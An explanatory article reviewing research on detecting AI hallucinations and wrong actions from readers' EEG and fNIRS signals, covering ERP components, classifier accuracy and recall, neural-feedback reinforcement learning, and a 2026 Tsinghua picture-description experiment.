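# Using EEG and other brain signals to detect errors and hallucinations in AI output

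## How a reader's brain activity can reveal an error in AI output

To detect AI errors from brain signals, researchers record a person's brain activity while they read or watch an AI system's output, then search the recording for signs that the person noticed a mistake. The method depends on a finding psychologists made decades before current AI systems existed. When people read a word that fits its context badly, or see a machine make a wrong move, the electrical activity of their brains changes within a second. Researchers now train classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones) to detect that change. In written output, they mainly look for hallucinations, which are fluent passages that are false or contradict the source they describe.

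Brain signals could give developers finer-grained feedback than the ratings or rankings of whole answers they mostly rely on now. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), a feasibility study from Brandenburg University of Technology, points out that such ratings arrive only once the answer is complete and give no reasons. A brain response, by contrast, follows within a second of the word that caused it.

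Suppose a person looks for a few seconds at a photograph of a dog carrying a stick. The photograph disappears, and an AI model's description of it appears on the screen one word at a time: "The dog is carrying a ball." Each word stays for three quarters of a second while electrodes on the person's scalp record the voltage. If the person notices that "ball" doesn't match the photograph, the voltage changes somewhat differently after that word than after a matching one. At the end, the person presses a key to report whether the sentence was right. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, ran an experiment of this form at Tsinghua University and trained classifiers on the recordings.

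Reading words one at a time is strange, but it lets the researcher know to the millisecond when the false word appeared. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) describes the need for well-defined onsets and reliable labels as a serious obstacle when people talk freely with an AI system.

### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, usually 32, 64 or 128 of them. *Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017) traces the signal to pyramidal cells, a type of neuron in the cortex. When one neuron signals to another, channels in the receiving cell's membrane open or close, and the electrical charge just outside the cell shifts. This shift, the postsynaptic potential, lasts up to 200 milliseconds (ms), long enough for the shifts of many neighbouring cells to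 add up to a detectable signal. The pulse that a neuron sends down its fibre lasts about 1 ms, and scalp electrodes do not detect it. Each EEG channel therefore reflects the summed inputs to a large population of cells, measured over time as the voltage difference between one electrode and a reference electrode.

Much of the voltage in an EEG recording has nothing to do with the word on the screen. Blinks and eye movements add large voltages. *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Crocker and Brouwer, 2023) lists three other kinds of disturbance in single-trial recordings: random noise, rhythmic activity such as alpha waves, and slow voltage drifts. The response to the word is so small by comparison that a person usually cannot see it in the raw trace.

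The standard remedy is averaging. The researcher cuts the recording into short stretches that all start at the same moment relative to a word, sorts them by condition (true words, false words) and averages each pile. In symbols, the voltage on trial *i* at time *t* after the word is

x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)

where *s* is the response that every trial in the pile shares and *n* is everything else. If *n* varies independently from trial to trial with standard deviation σ, the average of *N* trials contains *s* in full and a remainder of noise with standard deviation σ/√N. Take a response of 5 microvolts and noise of 10. On one trial the noise is twice the size of the response. Over 100 trials it shrinks to 1 microvolt and the response stands out clearly. The averaged waveform that remains is the event-related potential (ERP), the voltage change that follows an event such as a word.

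Aurnhammer and colleagues show how badly single trials can mislead. They compared the voltage in an early time window with the voltage in a later one across 2,027 trials from an experiment with 40 readers, and found a positive correlation of 0.67. But when they sorted the trials by early-window voltage, the groups already differed immediately after the word appeared, before a reader could have processed it. Slow drift had raised or lowered the voltage across whole trials. When the researchers modelled the trials with a regression method, they found that the two responses were inversely related.

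A monitor for AI output cannot average in this way, because it must judge each word from one person's first reading of it. A classifier partly compensates by combining signals from many electrodes and time points, using weights learned from hundreds of labelled trials. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* distinguished single brain responses to factually wrong words from single responses to correct ones with an average accuracy of 66% in 13 participants, compared with 50% expected by chance.

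Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood oxygen near the scalp. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb near-infrared light differently, so the device shines this light into the head and measures how much comes back. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, but the change takes several seconds to build up. At the reading pace of the example above, a person reads eight words in six seconds, so fNIRS can hardly show which word was wrong. It suits judging a longer stretch of behaviour. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) uses it to estimate how well an AI agent is performing while a person watches.

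### The responses to a wrong word and a wrong action

An ERP is a wave with several peaks, called components. Researchers name most components with a letter for the direction of the voltage (N for negative, P for positive) and a number for the approximate delay in milliseconds. The error-related potential (ErrP) doesn't follow this scheme, because the name refers to the whole wave that follows a perceived mistake, whether one's own or a machine's. The ErrP timings in the table below come from *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of how the ErrP is used in machines that people control through brain signals. The other rows draw on Beres and on Zhu and colleagues.

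| Response | Direction and timing | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| N100 | Negative, about 100 ms after the word | Early visual processing and attention |
| P200 | Positive, about 200 ms | Attention to something salient, complex or unexpected |
| N400 | Negative, about 400 ms | Retrieval of a word's meaning, or its integration into the context |
| P600 | Positive, about 600 ms (roughly 500–800 ms) | Re-analysis of something that does not fit |
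| ErrP after a machine's error | Positive at about 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms | The outcome differs from the one the person expected |

Beres describes the early components as largely automatic and the later ones as closer to conscious thought, but warns that this division does not always hold. The N100 and P200 are weak evidence of an error on their own, because many things that attract attention can enlarge them.

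The N400 is more closely tied to meaning. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard first reported it in 1980, after showing people sentences such as "I take my coffee with cream and dog" one word at a time. Most words evoke some N400, so what matters for detection is how much larger the wave is after a word that fits badly than after one that fits well. *Category Mistakes Electrified* calls this difference the N400 *effect*. Oddity alone does not produce the effect. Beres notes that neither a final word in capital letters nor a simple grammatical slip like "four leg" changes the N400.

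Spoken and signed words, drawings, photographs and videos can also evoke an N400, as Kutas and Federmeier (2011) review in *Thirty years and counting*. The mismatch can also be between a sentence and what the reader sees. Knoeferle, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Comprehending how visual context influences incremental sentence processing*, recorded ERPs while people read a sentence whose verb did or did not match an action they had just seen in a picture, a task close to checking an AI caption. In *Graded expectations in visually situated comprehension*, a verb such as "spills" evoked a larger negative wave at about 400 ms when the scene contained nothing that could spill. The N400 is also comparatively large. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* reanalysed a standard set of ERP experiments and found that the N400 and the response to one's own errors had the largest amplitudes.

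A hallucination is usually a sentence that makes sense but is false. A 2004 experiment in Nijmegen compared how the brain responds to false statements and to nonsense. Thirty people read Dutch sentences in three versions, for example that Dutch trains are yellow (true, and known to Dutch people), white (sensible but false) or sour (nonsensical). Both "white" and "sour" evoked a larger N400 than "yellow". The two effects began about 300 ms after the word and peaked at the same time, and the effect for "sour" was only slightly larger. The readers' brains thus responded to falsehood as fast as to nonsense, with no separate later stage for checking the facts once the sentence was understood.

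The three versions in that design used different words, so the words themselves could have caused some of the difference. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) adapted the experiment to use the same critical word in every condition, and their results agreed with the original.

The Nijmegen result depends on the reader's knowledge and on the context. Someone who has never seen a Dutch train has no reason to find "white" wrong. In a cartoon-like story about a peanut in love, readers showed a smaller N400 when the text called the peanut "in love" than when it called the peanut "salted", even though only salted peanuts exist. *The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension* (Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort, 2007) examined how context and knowledge interact by putting short passages before true and false sentences. The N400 tracks how well a word fits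 what the reader knows and has just read, so it is a usable stand-in for truth when the reader's knowledge is correct and the context isn't misleading.

Psychologists first tied the P600 to grammar, and Beres also reports it for violations of expected structure in music and arithmetic. Researchers later found it after grammatical sentences with an implausible meaning. A well-known Dutch example, translated word for word, is "the javelin has the athletes thrown". It evokes a larger P600 than the sensible version, but not a larger N400. Aurnhammer and colleagues argue that the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the sentence so far. On this theory, "thrown" is easy to retrieve after "javelin" and "athletes" but hard to fit into the sentence. In rival theories, the brain analyzes the sentence in two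 or more parallel streams, and the P600 reflects a conflict between them.

The dispute matters for detecting errors in AI output because language models tend to make errors with words that fit the topic, and a reader may retrieve such a word from memory as easily as the true one. If Aurnhammer and colleagues are right, a classifier that used only the N400 window would miss some of these errors that the P600 window could reveal.

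A separate line of research, on actions instead of sentences, studies the ErrP. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four situations in which it occurs: people notice their own slip, learn from feedback that an earlier choice was wrong, watch another person or a machine make a mistake, or see a brain-controlled device do something they did not intend. A person supervising an AI agent is mostly in the third situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes the response as automatic and involuntary, which appeals to engineers because people can give feedback without stopping to press anything. The response still requires attention. Chavarriaga and colleagues report smaller ErrPs in people who monitor a device than in people who control it, though the recordings they show for this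 come from groups of only six and four people.

### From the error to the flag

A brain recording can expose an error only if the AI system produces something false, the reader recognises it as false, that recognition changes the reader's brain activity, and a classifier detects the change amid the noise and flags the item. The classifier receives only the brain recording, not the text or the facts. Two readers of the same sentence can therefore produce opposite results, and a reader who wrongly believes that a true sentence is false may well trigger a flag.

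How often the chain succeeds depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the share of errors that the reader recognises. Let *d* be the share of recognised errors that the classifier flags, and *m* the share of missed errors (those that the reader accepts as right) that it flags. The share of all faulty items that receive a flag, which statisticians call recall, is then

recall = r·d + (1 − r)·m

The formula splits the faulty items into those the reader recognised and those the reader missed, then adds up the flags in each group. With r = 0.6, d = 0.9 and m = 0.1, recall is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. If the classifier flagged every error the reader recognised (d = 1), recall would rise only to 0.64. With the original classifier and a reader who recognised more errors (r = 0.9), it would rise to 0.82.

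Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the classifier flags, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Most classifiers score each item, and the user chooses a threshold above which an item is flagged. For example, a set of nine sentences might include four faulty ones, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and five sound ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The reader recognised the errors in the first three faulty sentences but missed the one in the fourth.

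| Threshold | Faulty items flagged | Recall | Sound items flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 5 | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.65, the classifier flags two of the three errors the reader recognised but not the one the reader missed, so the formula gives 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which matches the table. The classifier flags the missed error only when the threshold drops to 0.15, where it flags nearly every item. If missed errors leave no trace in the recording, the classifier will generally flag them about as often as it flags sound items, so *m* will be about the same as the false-alarm rate.

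Researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine sentences, four faulty and five sound, form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The faulty sentence scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. If the researcher first excludes the missed error, the faulty sentence scores higher in 14 of the remaining 15 pairs, and the AUC rises to 0.93 even though the classifier and recordings are the same.

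## Choosing the signal: false statements, wrong actions and unsatisfying results

The choice of signal depends on which fault the monitor has to detect, because a classifier learns to separate whatever two groups of recordings the researcher gives it. If one group was recorded after false words and the other after true words, the classifier learns a difference that accompanies falsehood. If people liked the images in one group and disliked those in the other, it learns a difference that accompanies liking. A developer could call both classifiers detectors of bad AI output, but they may give different results for a true sentence that the reader hates.

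### False statements in text

A classifier for false statements works on the second or so of EEG after the critical word, where the N400 and P600 appear.

The 66% accuracy that *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports for factually wrong words came from a small, carefully controlled experiment. The Brandenburg researchers tested 18 students and kept the data of 13. They recorded from 64 electrodes, averaged the voltage within short time windows, and classified the averages with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two groups. They calculated the accuracy offline, on isolated sentences of the same kind that they used for training. Participants had also held a simulated conversation with a chatbot, but the researchers left those recordings for a separate study. Accuracy in a conversation could well be lower.

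The same students also took part in a test of moral judgement. They watched 16 news clips on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, and read ten comments after each, one word at a time. The researchers had selected the students using four attitude questionnaires, so they could write five comments per clip that the students would agree with and five that they would reject. From 600 ms of EEG, a classifier separated morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy, but further classifiers failed to separate agreement from disagreement.

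Moral disagreement can also enlarge the N400, which complicates error detection. In a 2009 experiment that the Brandenburg researchers cite, people with Christian values read statements such as "I think euthanasia is acceptable", and words that clashed with their values evoked larger N400s. Other work found a larger P200 both for words that contradicted readers' knowledge and for words that contradicted their values. A classifier trained only on false sentences and inoffensive true ones may therefore flag a true sentence that offends the reader. To prevent this, training sets for factual errors need objectionable true sentences labelled as correct. Zhu and colleagues' experiment, covered in the next section, used text written by AI models and so comes closer to the errors that matter in practice.

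### Wrong actions by a machine

When an AI system acts instead of writing, the usual signal is the error-related potential (ErrP). Researchers first used it with machines to correct brain-computer interfaces, which often misread their users' commands. Psychologists already knew that people produce an error response after their own mistakes. In 2008, *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain-Computer Interaction*, by Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán, reported that people also produce one when the interface makes the mistake, and that a classifier could recognise it on single trials. An interface could therefore cancel a command if an ErrP followed it.

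Salazar-Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to a physical robot in 2017. A person watched the robot choose between two options, and if the classifier detected an ErrP, the robot switched to the other one. The robot needed no further instruction because ruling out one option left only the other. An AI agent with twenty possible next steps learns much less from the same signal, because ruling out one step still leaves nineteen.

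Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Microsoft Research Asia developed Neural Value Alignment, a 2026 method, to extract more information from the brain's response. According to KAIST, the researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks, and found different patterns depending on what had gone wrong. A *reward prediction error* occurs when the AI system pursues the wrong goal. A *state prediction error* occurs when the goal is right but the system takes an unexpected route to it. The two errors together produced another distinct pattern.

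New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* illustrates the distinction with a household robot. A person who wants water asks the robot for a drink. If the robot brings coffee, it has misunderstood the goal. This causes a reward prediction error, so the algorithm searches again for what the person wants. If the robot ignores the bottle of water beside the person and fills a glass from the kitchen tap, it has the right goal but has chosen an unexpected method. After this state prediction error, the algorithm keeps the goal and changes the plan.

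The researchers tested this correction step in simulation. The version that used both kinds of error adapted faster after a sudden change of goal than versions that used only one kind or relied on the person's visible behaviour. It also performed better when some of the neural feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the decoding accuracy, so readers cannot judge from it how often the system would confuse a wrong goal with a wrong method in a real person. That confusion would lead the algorithm to abandon a correct goal or keep pursuing a wrong one.

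The tap-water example also shows that the signal is only loosely tied to error. The person's brain registers a departure from what they expected, whether or not the robot's choice was bad. Tap water may be just as good as bottled water, and the robot may have detected that the bottle was empty.

### Robots that learn from error responses

Several groups have used ErrPs for training instead of immediate correction. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The simplest reward for a robot arm is a bonus for finishing the task, perhaps with a penalty for collisions. An untrained arm may make thousands of attempts without earning the bonus. An ErrP could signal much earlier that the arm is moving the wrong way.

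In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) tested this with a simulated arm that had to carry a can past obstacles. During training, they replayed existing brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot behave as expected or make mistakes. The ErrP classifier was 70% to 90% accurate for most of these people. In the last phase of training, arms with only the simple reward never succeeded. Arms that also received the decoded brain feedback succeeded 39% of the time, and arms with a detailed reward designed by hand succeeded 54% of the time.

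A follow-up from the same university, by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, examined how much weight the brain signal should have. At each step *t*, the classifier estimates the probability p_t that the observer perceived an error, and the arm receives the reward

r_total(t) = r_env(t) + α(0.5 − p_t)

where r_env is the ordinary reward for success and collisions, and α is the weight of the brain signal. If p_t is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.09. If p_t is 0.2, it gains 0.09. An undecided classifier (p_t = 0.5) has no effect.

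| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate (± spread) | Mean collisions (± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Success peaked at a weight of 0.3 and fell below the starting level at 0.5. The researchers suggest that a high weight amplifies the noise in the brain signal and makes the arm overcautious. The low collision count at 0.5 fits that explanation, because an arm that barely attempts the task will have few collisions, but the results vary far too much to confirm it. In the earlier experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments converted the classifier's output into reward differently, so their weights are not directly comparable, and neither experiment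 gives developers a weight they can safely reuse.

If the spreads in the success rates are standard deviations, they are close to the largest possible for rates between 0 and 1. A set of runs that either always succeeded or always failed, with a mean of 0.22, would have a standard deviation of 0.41. Most arms apparently learned the task almost completely or hardly at all. The rise from 0.22 to 0.37 therefore means that more runs ended in success, and a few lucky runs could account for much of it.

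A more basic difficulty is that Kim, Shin and Jang do not explain how they matched each brain recording to a good or bad move by the simulated robot arm. They describe only feeding the recordings to the classifier in sequence. If a recording of someone noticing a mistake were paired with a good move, the arm would get the wrong feedback. Neither experiment included a control with shuffled recordings or random feedback, which would show whether the content of the brain signal mattered.

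Even so, training can tolerate noisier ErrP estimates than monitoring can. Suppose the average estimate of p is 0.6 after bad moves and 0.4 after good ones, with a lot of noise around both averages. Any single estimate is nearly useless, but over hundreds of repetitions the noise cancels out, as it does in an averaged ERP, and bad moves receive a larger average penalty. Success in robot training would therefore not show that the classifier can judge individual outputs.

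### Surprise and effort at the wheel

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed the person from the training loop altogether. They recorded EEG from people driving in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning. They kept 20 of the 32 participants and excluded the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement with the task. They measured the P3, a positive wave that appears about 300 to 500 ms after a surprising event.

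The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from images of the road scene whether a driver would show a large or a small response. It was right 82% of the time. The network received only images, so this figure is not the accuracy of an EEG classifier. The researchers then used the network to train a simulated car to drive, reducing the car's reward in scenes where it predicted a large response. Nobody had to wear electrodes during that training because the network's predictions replaced the EEG.

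In the emergency-braking task, cars trained with this penalty reached a driving score of 79 ± 31 out of 100, while cars trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty scored 16 ± 19. The next-best method, which scored 66 ± 39, learned from 2,000 pairs of video clips that three people compared over about ten hours. In a left-turn task, the same three methods scored 57, 45 and 49, respectively. In emergency braking, the gain from adding the penalty is large, but the lead over human comparisons is small relative to the spread between training runs. None of the comparison methods used a network trained on shuffled brain responses, so part of the benefit could come from any extra penalty for scenes in which the car ahead is braking.

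The study is indirect evidence about error detection because the AI system made no mistake. Instead, another car surprised the participants while they were driving. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the P3 as a sign of cognitive effort. The response to the braking car was much smaller in sessions where an AI system handled the acceleration and braking and the person only steered. This matters for oversight because someone who supervises an AI system is more like the person who only steered than the one who also controlled the speed.

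### Satisfaction with images and text

Sometimes the output contains no definite mistake, but the person wants something else. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this case, the Brain–LLM Interface Dataset. The work is intended for people who cannot type or speak because of illness or injury, although the ten participants were healthy. Each participant completed 130 trials, in which they read a prompt for five seconds, saw it with an AI-generated image for three seconds, and then pressed a key to report whether they were satisfied. The prompts mixed checkable requirements, such as a number of objects, with matters of taste.

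The best classifier was a large neural network that other researchers had pretrained on general EEG recordings. It reached 80.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.88. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, reached 77.9% accuracy, and a small neural network trained from scratch reached 70.2%. With about a hundred usable trials per person, a more complex network does not necessarily do better.

Two design choices make the task easier than everyday use. Participants rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the trials in which the two ratings disagreed. They argue that hesitant responses lack a clear error signal. They may be right, but real users are often undecided, and the classifier would have to label those responses too. The researchers also used only the part of each recording from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the key press, which marks roughly when the person decided. A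 system meant to spare people the key press would have to find that moment some other way.

In a further test, whenever the classifier labelled the person as dissatisfied, a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) critiqued the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator made a new image, up to five times. Five people judged the results. The share of satisfactory images rose from 65% at the first attempt to 92% at the end with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the older Stable Diffusion XL.

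These comparisons leave the contribution of the EEG unclear. Zhang and colleagues compared the final image with the first one, but not with one that the multimodal model had refined without brain signals. Either the rewriting alone or the classifier's selection of images alone might have produced much of the gain. Suppose rewriting did nothing and every new image had the same 65% chance of pleasing the person. A classifier that was right 80% of the time for both good and bad images would accept a good image with probability 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and a bad one with probability 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. About 88% of the accepted images would then be good (0.52 out of 0.59), close to the observed 92%. Real images are not independent draws, because some prompts are harder than others, so the calculation only shows that selection is a possible explanation, as rewriting is. A control group in which the system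 refined every image the same number of times, regardless of the EEG, would help to separate the two.

For written text, Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried to replace people's explicit preferences with EEG. They used an existing collection of recordings from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. For each pair of sentences, they treated the more positive one as preferred. They then trained a language model to give each sentence a score *s*, with the loss

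log(1 + exp(−[s(preferred) − s(other)]))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred sentence scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so training pushes the preferred sentence's score up.

The scoring model received the text of each sentence as well as the EEG. It ranked 79.3% of the pairs correctly with text alone, 82.9% with text and EEG, and 75.4% with text and random noise. Adding EEG improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over text alone. The comparison with noise overstates the benefit of EEG, because the noise made the model less accurate.

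Harada and Oseki used the resulting preferences to train a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write more positive reviews. It did about as well as a model trained on the same number of pairs with explicit human ratings. But "better" in this experiment meant "more positive", and the trained model could turn a sceptical opening about a film into enthusiastic praise. A system trained on the same signal to assess factual text might reward pleasant claims over accurate ones.

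*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* had more participants but a weaker result. It recorded 21 people while they compared pairs of answers from models that process both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer the person preferred. But adding the EEG to a reward model, a program already trained to predict preferences from the answers themselves, did not outperform the reward model alone, although real EEG did better than noise. A brain signal can contain information about preferences without improving the predictions if the reward model has already obtained that information from the answers. A monitor that uses EEG should therefore be compared with the best automatic checker that doesn't.

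*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) goes a step further and makes that comparison for every item separately. The 2026 work on selective EEG fusion defines the system gain for an item as the reduction in prediction error when the EEG-informed prediction replaces the existing one:

gain = loss(existing prediction) − loss(prediction with EEG)

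Adding EEG to an existing checker can improve its predictions on average while making some of them worse. For example, suppose the loss is squared error and the right answer is 1 for each of two faulty items. If the checker gives the first item a score of 0.9 and the EEG lowers it to 0.7, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09, a gain of −0.08. If the EEG raises the second item's score from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. The average gain is 0.06. The method also tests whether a gain depends on using the item's own recording. If a recording from another item helps just as much, the improvement doesn't come from the person's response to this one.

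### Blood oxygen and longer stretches of behaviour

An AI agent can also perform badly over several seconds without making a single identifiable mistake. The NEURO-LOOP project at Tufts University studied this case with fNIRS. Its paper *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* recorded 25 people as they watched an agent control a robot arm, land a simulated spacecraft and play *Flappy Bird*. Classifiers sorted stretches of the recordings by how well the agent had performed.

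The average F1 score was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three (optimal, sub-optimal and poor). F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. If the levels were equally common, random guessing would give about 50% and 33%. The researchers also had participants demonstrate the tasks themselves, as a benchmark for explicit feedback. Participants reported a higher mental workload when they demonstrated than when they watched, so passive feedback seems easier to give.

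The labels in NEURO-LOOP came from the agent's behaviour. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), a follow-up that used such recordings to train a robot, acknowledges that these labels may not match what the participant thought. A participant who fails to notice that the spacecraft is drifting still contributes a recording labelled "poor", and one who dislikes an efficient but jerky manoeuvre contributes a recording labelled "optimal". Such mismatches teach the classifier the wrong association and make its measured accuracy hard to interpret, because a correct reading of the person can be counted as an error.

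The follow-up used four-second windows, so it did not have to identify which action within a window caused the response. The researchers left the delay between an action and the change in blood oxygen for future work. At this resolution, the signal could show that an agent's recent behaviour is worth checking, but a person would still have to find the fault.

### Why these signals do not measure truth

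Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant when the last train leaves. If the assistant correctly says that it left ten minutes ago, the traveller is dissatisfied, and a classifier trained on satisfaction would probably flag the answer. If the assistant invents a train that leaves in twenty minutes, the answer leaves the traveller stranded. But neither a satisfaction classifier nor one based on the N400 would have much to detect, because the traveller is pleased with the answer and knows nothing that contradicts it.

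Surprise is also an unreliable sign of a false statement. A true report that the station has closed for a month may startle the traveller, while a plausible but wrong departure time may go unnoticed. Wrong actions and false statements can occur separately. If the assistant opens the calendar instead of the timetable, the traveller may produce an ErrP even though the assistant has said nothing false. If it opens the right timetable but misquotes it, every visible action looks correct.

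A factual error that the reader recognises may well also cause surprise and dissatisfaction, so a classifier for satisfaction could flag some factual errors. Its accuracy on satisfaction doesn't show how many it would flag. To find out, a researcher would have to test it on statements whose truth varies independently of whether the reader likes or expects them.

An AI agent that both writes and acts can fail in several ways. Running several classifiers at once may catch more of these faults, but each classifier adds its own false alarms. If two classifiers each independently flag 10% of sound items, together they flag 19% of them (1 − 0.9²). An extra signal is worth including only if it catches enough additional faults to justify the extra checking.

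The delays in the table run from the word, action or event unless the entry gives another reference point.

| Fault or event | Signal | Delay | Best evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False word in a text | EEG: N400 and P600 | About 400–800 ms | *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*: 66% accuracy in 13 readers, on test sentences only. Zhu and colleagues tested AI-written text. |
| Wrong action by a machine | EEG: ErrP | About 200–320 ms | Kim and colleagues: mostly 70–90% accuracy in 12 observers, with replayed recordings |
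| Wrong goal or unexpected method | EEG: reward and state prediction errors | Not given in the announcement | KAIST: distinct patterns in people, but correction tested only in simulation |
| Sudden event that demands a reaction | EEG: P3 | About 300–500 ms | Zhuang and colleagues: clear response in 20 drivers, but to another car and not to an AI error |
| Unsatisfying image | EEG before the person's decision | 2.3 to 0.3 s before the key press | Zhang and colleagues: 80.7% accuracy in 10 people, without inconsistent ratings |
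| Poor performance over several seconds | fNIRS: blood oxygen | Several seconds | *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*: F1 of 67% in 25 people, with labels from the agent's behaviour |

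## Recording and classifying responses to hallucinated text: the 2026 Tsinghua experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested EEG on hallucinations that an AI model had actually produced, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in 2026. Their experiment includes every step a developer would have to repeat: finding false sentences, recording readers' EEG, labelling the recordings, and testing a classifier on readers it was not trained on.

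### Pictures and sentences

The 27 participants, 16 women and 11 men, were between 19 and 30 years old. Most were students, in subjects from chemistry to computer science, and a few came from outside the university. This variety made factual questions unsuitable. A chemist may notice a false claim about a solvent that an engineer accepts, so the recordings would partly reflect what each person had studied. Zhu and colleagues instead had participants check a description against a photograph, which needs very little prior knowledge because everyone gets the relevant facts from the same picture.

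The photographs came from AMBER, a set of 1,004 images for testing multimodal models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *AMBER* how they hand-picked images with clear content and discarded those too hard to annotate. For the rest, annotators listed the visible objects, their attributes, and which objects touched each other. They also listed absent objects that a model might hallucinate from the scene.

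Zhu and colleagues used AMBER's three types of hallucination. An entity hallucination names an object that isn't in the picture. An attribute hallucination describes an object that is in the picture but gets its state (such as colour), number or action wrong. A relation hallucination misstates how two objects are connected.

The descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model released in 2025. The researchers selected 60 descriptions that contained a hallucination and took one clearly false sentence and one accurate sentence from each, so both sentences in a pair came from the same model and had the same subject. There were 27 entity errors, 26 attribute errors (11 of number, 10 of state and 5 of action) and 13 relation errors. These add up to 66, not 60. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a few sentences with two errors would account for it.

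The researchers also used GPT-4 to check whether each sentence conflicted with general knowledge. This was meant to ensure that participants could find the error only by comparing the sentence with the photograph. For example, "The dog is carrying a ball" would pass even if the photograph showed a stick, but "The dog is reading a newspaper" would fail because a reader could reject it without seeing the photograph.

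Hand selection makes the comparison clean, but it favours errors that people can see. Half the sentences were false, a much higher share than a reader would normally encounter. When Wang and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, between 5% and 22% of the objects the models described were not in the picture.

### One trial

Each trial began with a photograph shown for six seconds. A cross then appeared for one second to steady the participant's gaze. The sentence followed, one word every 750 ms, and the participant pressed a key to report whether it matched the photograph. The researchers recorded EEG throughout, with event markers showing when each word appeared.

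Participants had to check each sentence against their memory of the photograph, which had been gone for almost eight seconds by the time the tenth word appeared. Someone who remembers seeing birds on a fence may not remember whether there were four or five.

The procedure is slow. A trial with a ten-word sentence takes 14.5 seconds, including the photograph and the cross, so 120 such trials take 29 minutes even if the participant answers instantly. Each session lasted about an hour and a half, with half an hour for fitting the equipment and giving instructions, and produced recordings of only 60 false sentences per person.

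The reading pace came from an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Human Reading Comprehension with Brain Signals*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) had 21 students read a question and then a sentence that might answer it. They compared brain responses to words that gave the answer with responses to other words. They based the pace on earlier research into how far the response to one word carries over into the next.

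Ye and colleagues also describe how to clean such recordings, and Zhu and colleagues cite the paper for their own analysis. Ye and colleagues first expressed every voltage relative to the average of two electrodes near the ears. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 30 Hz, removed signals caused by the eyes, heart and muscles, and marked any one-second stretch as bad if the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts. Finally, they set the average voltage in the 200 ms before each word to zero, which removes slow drift.

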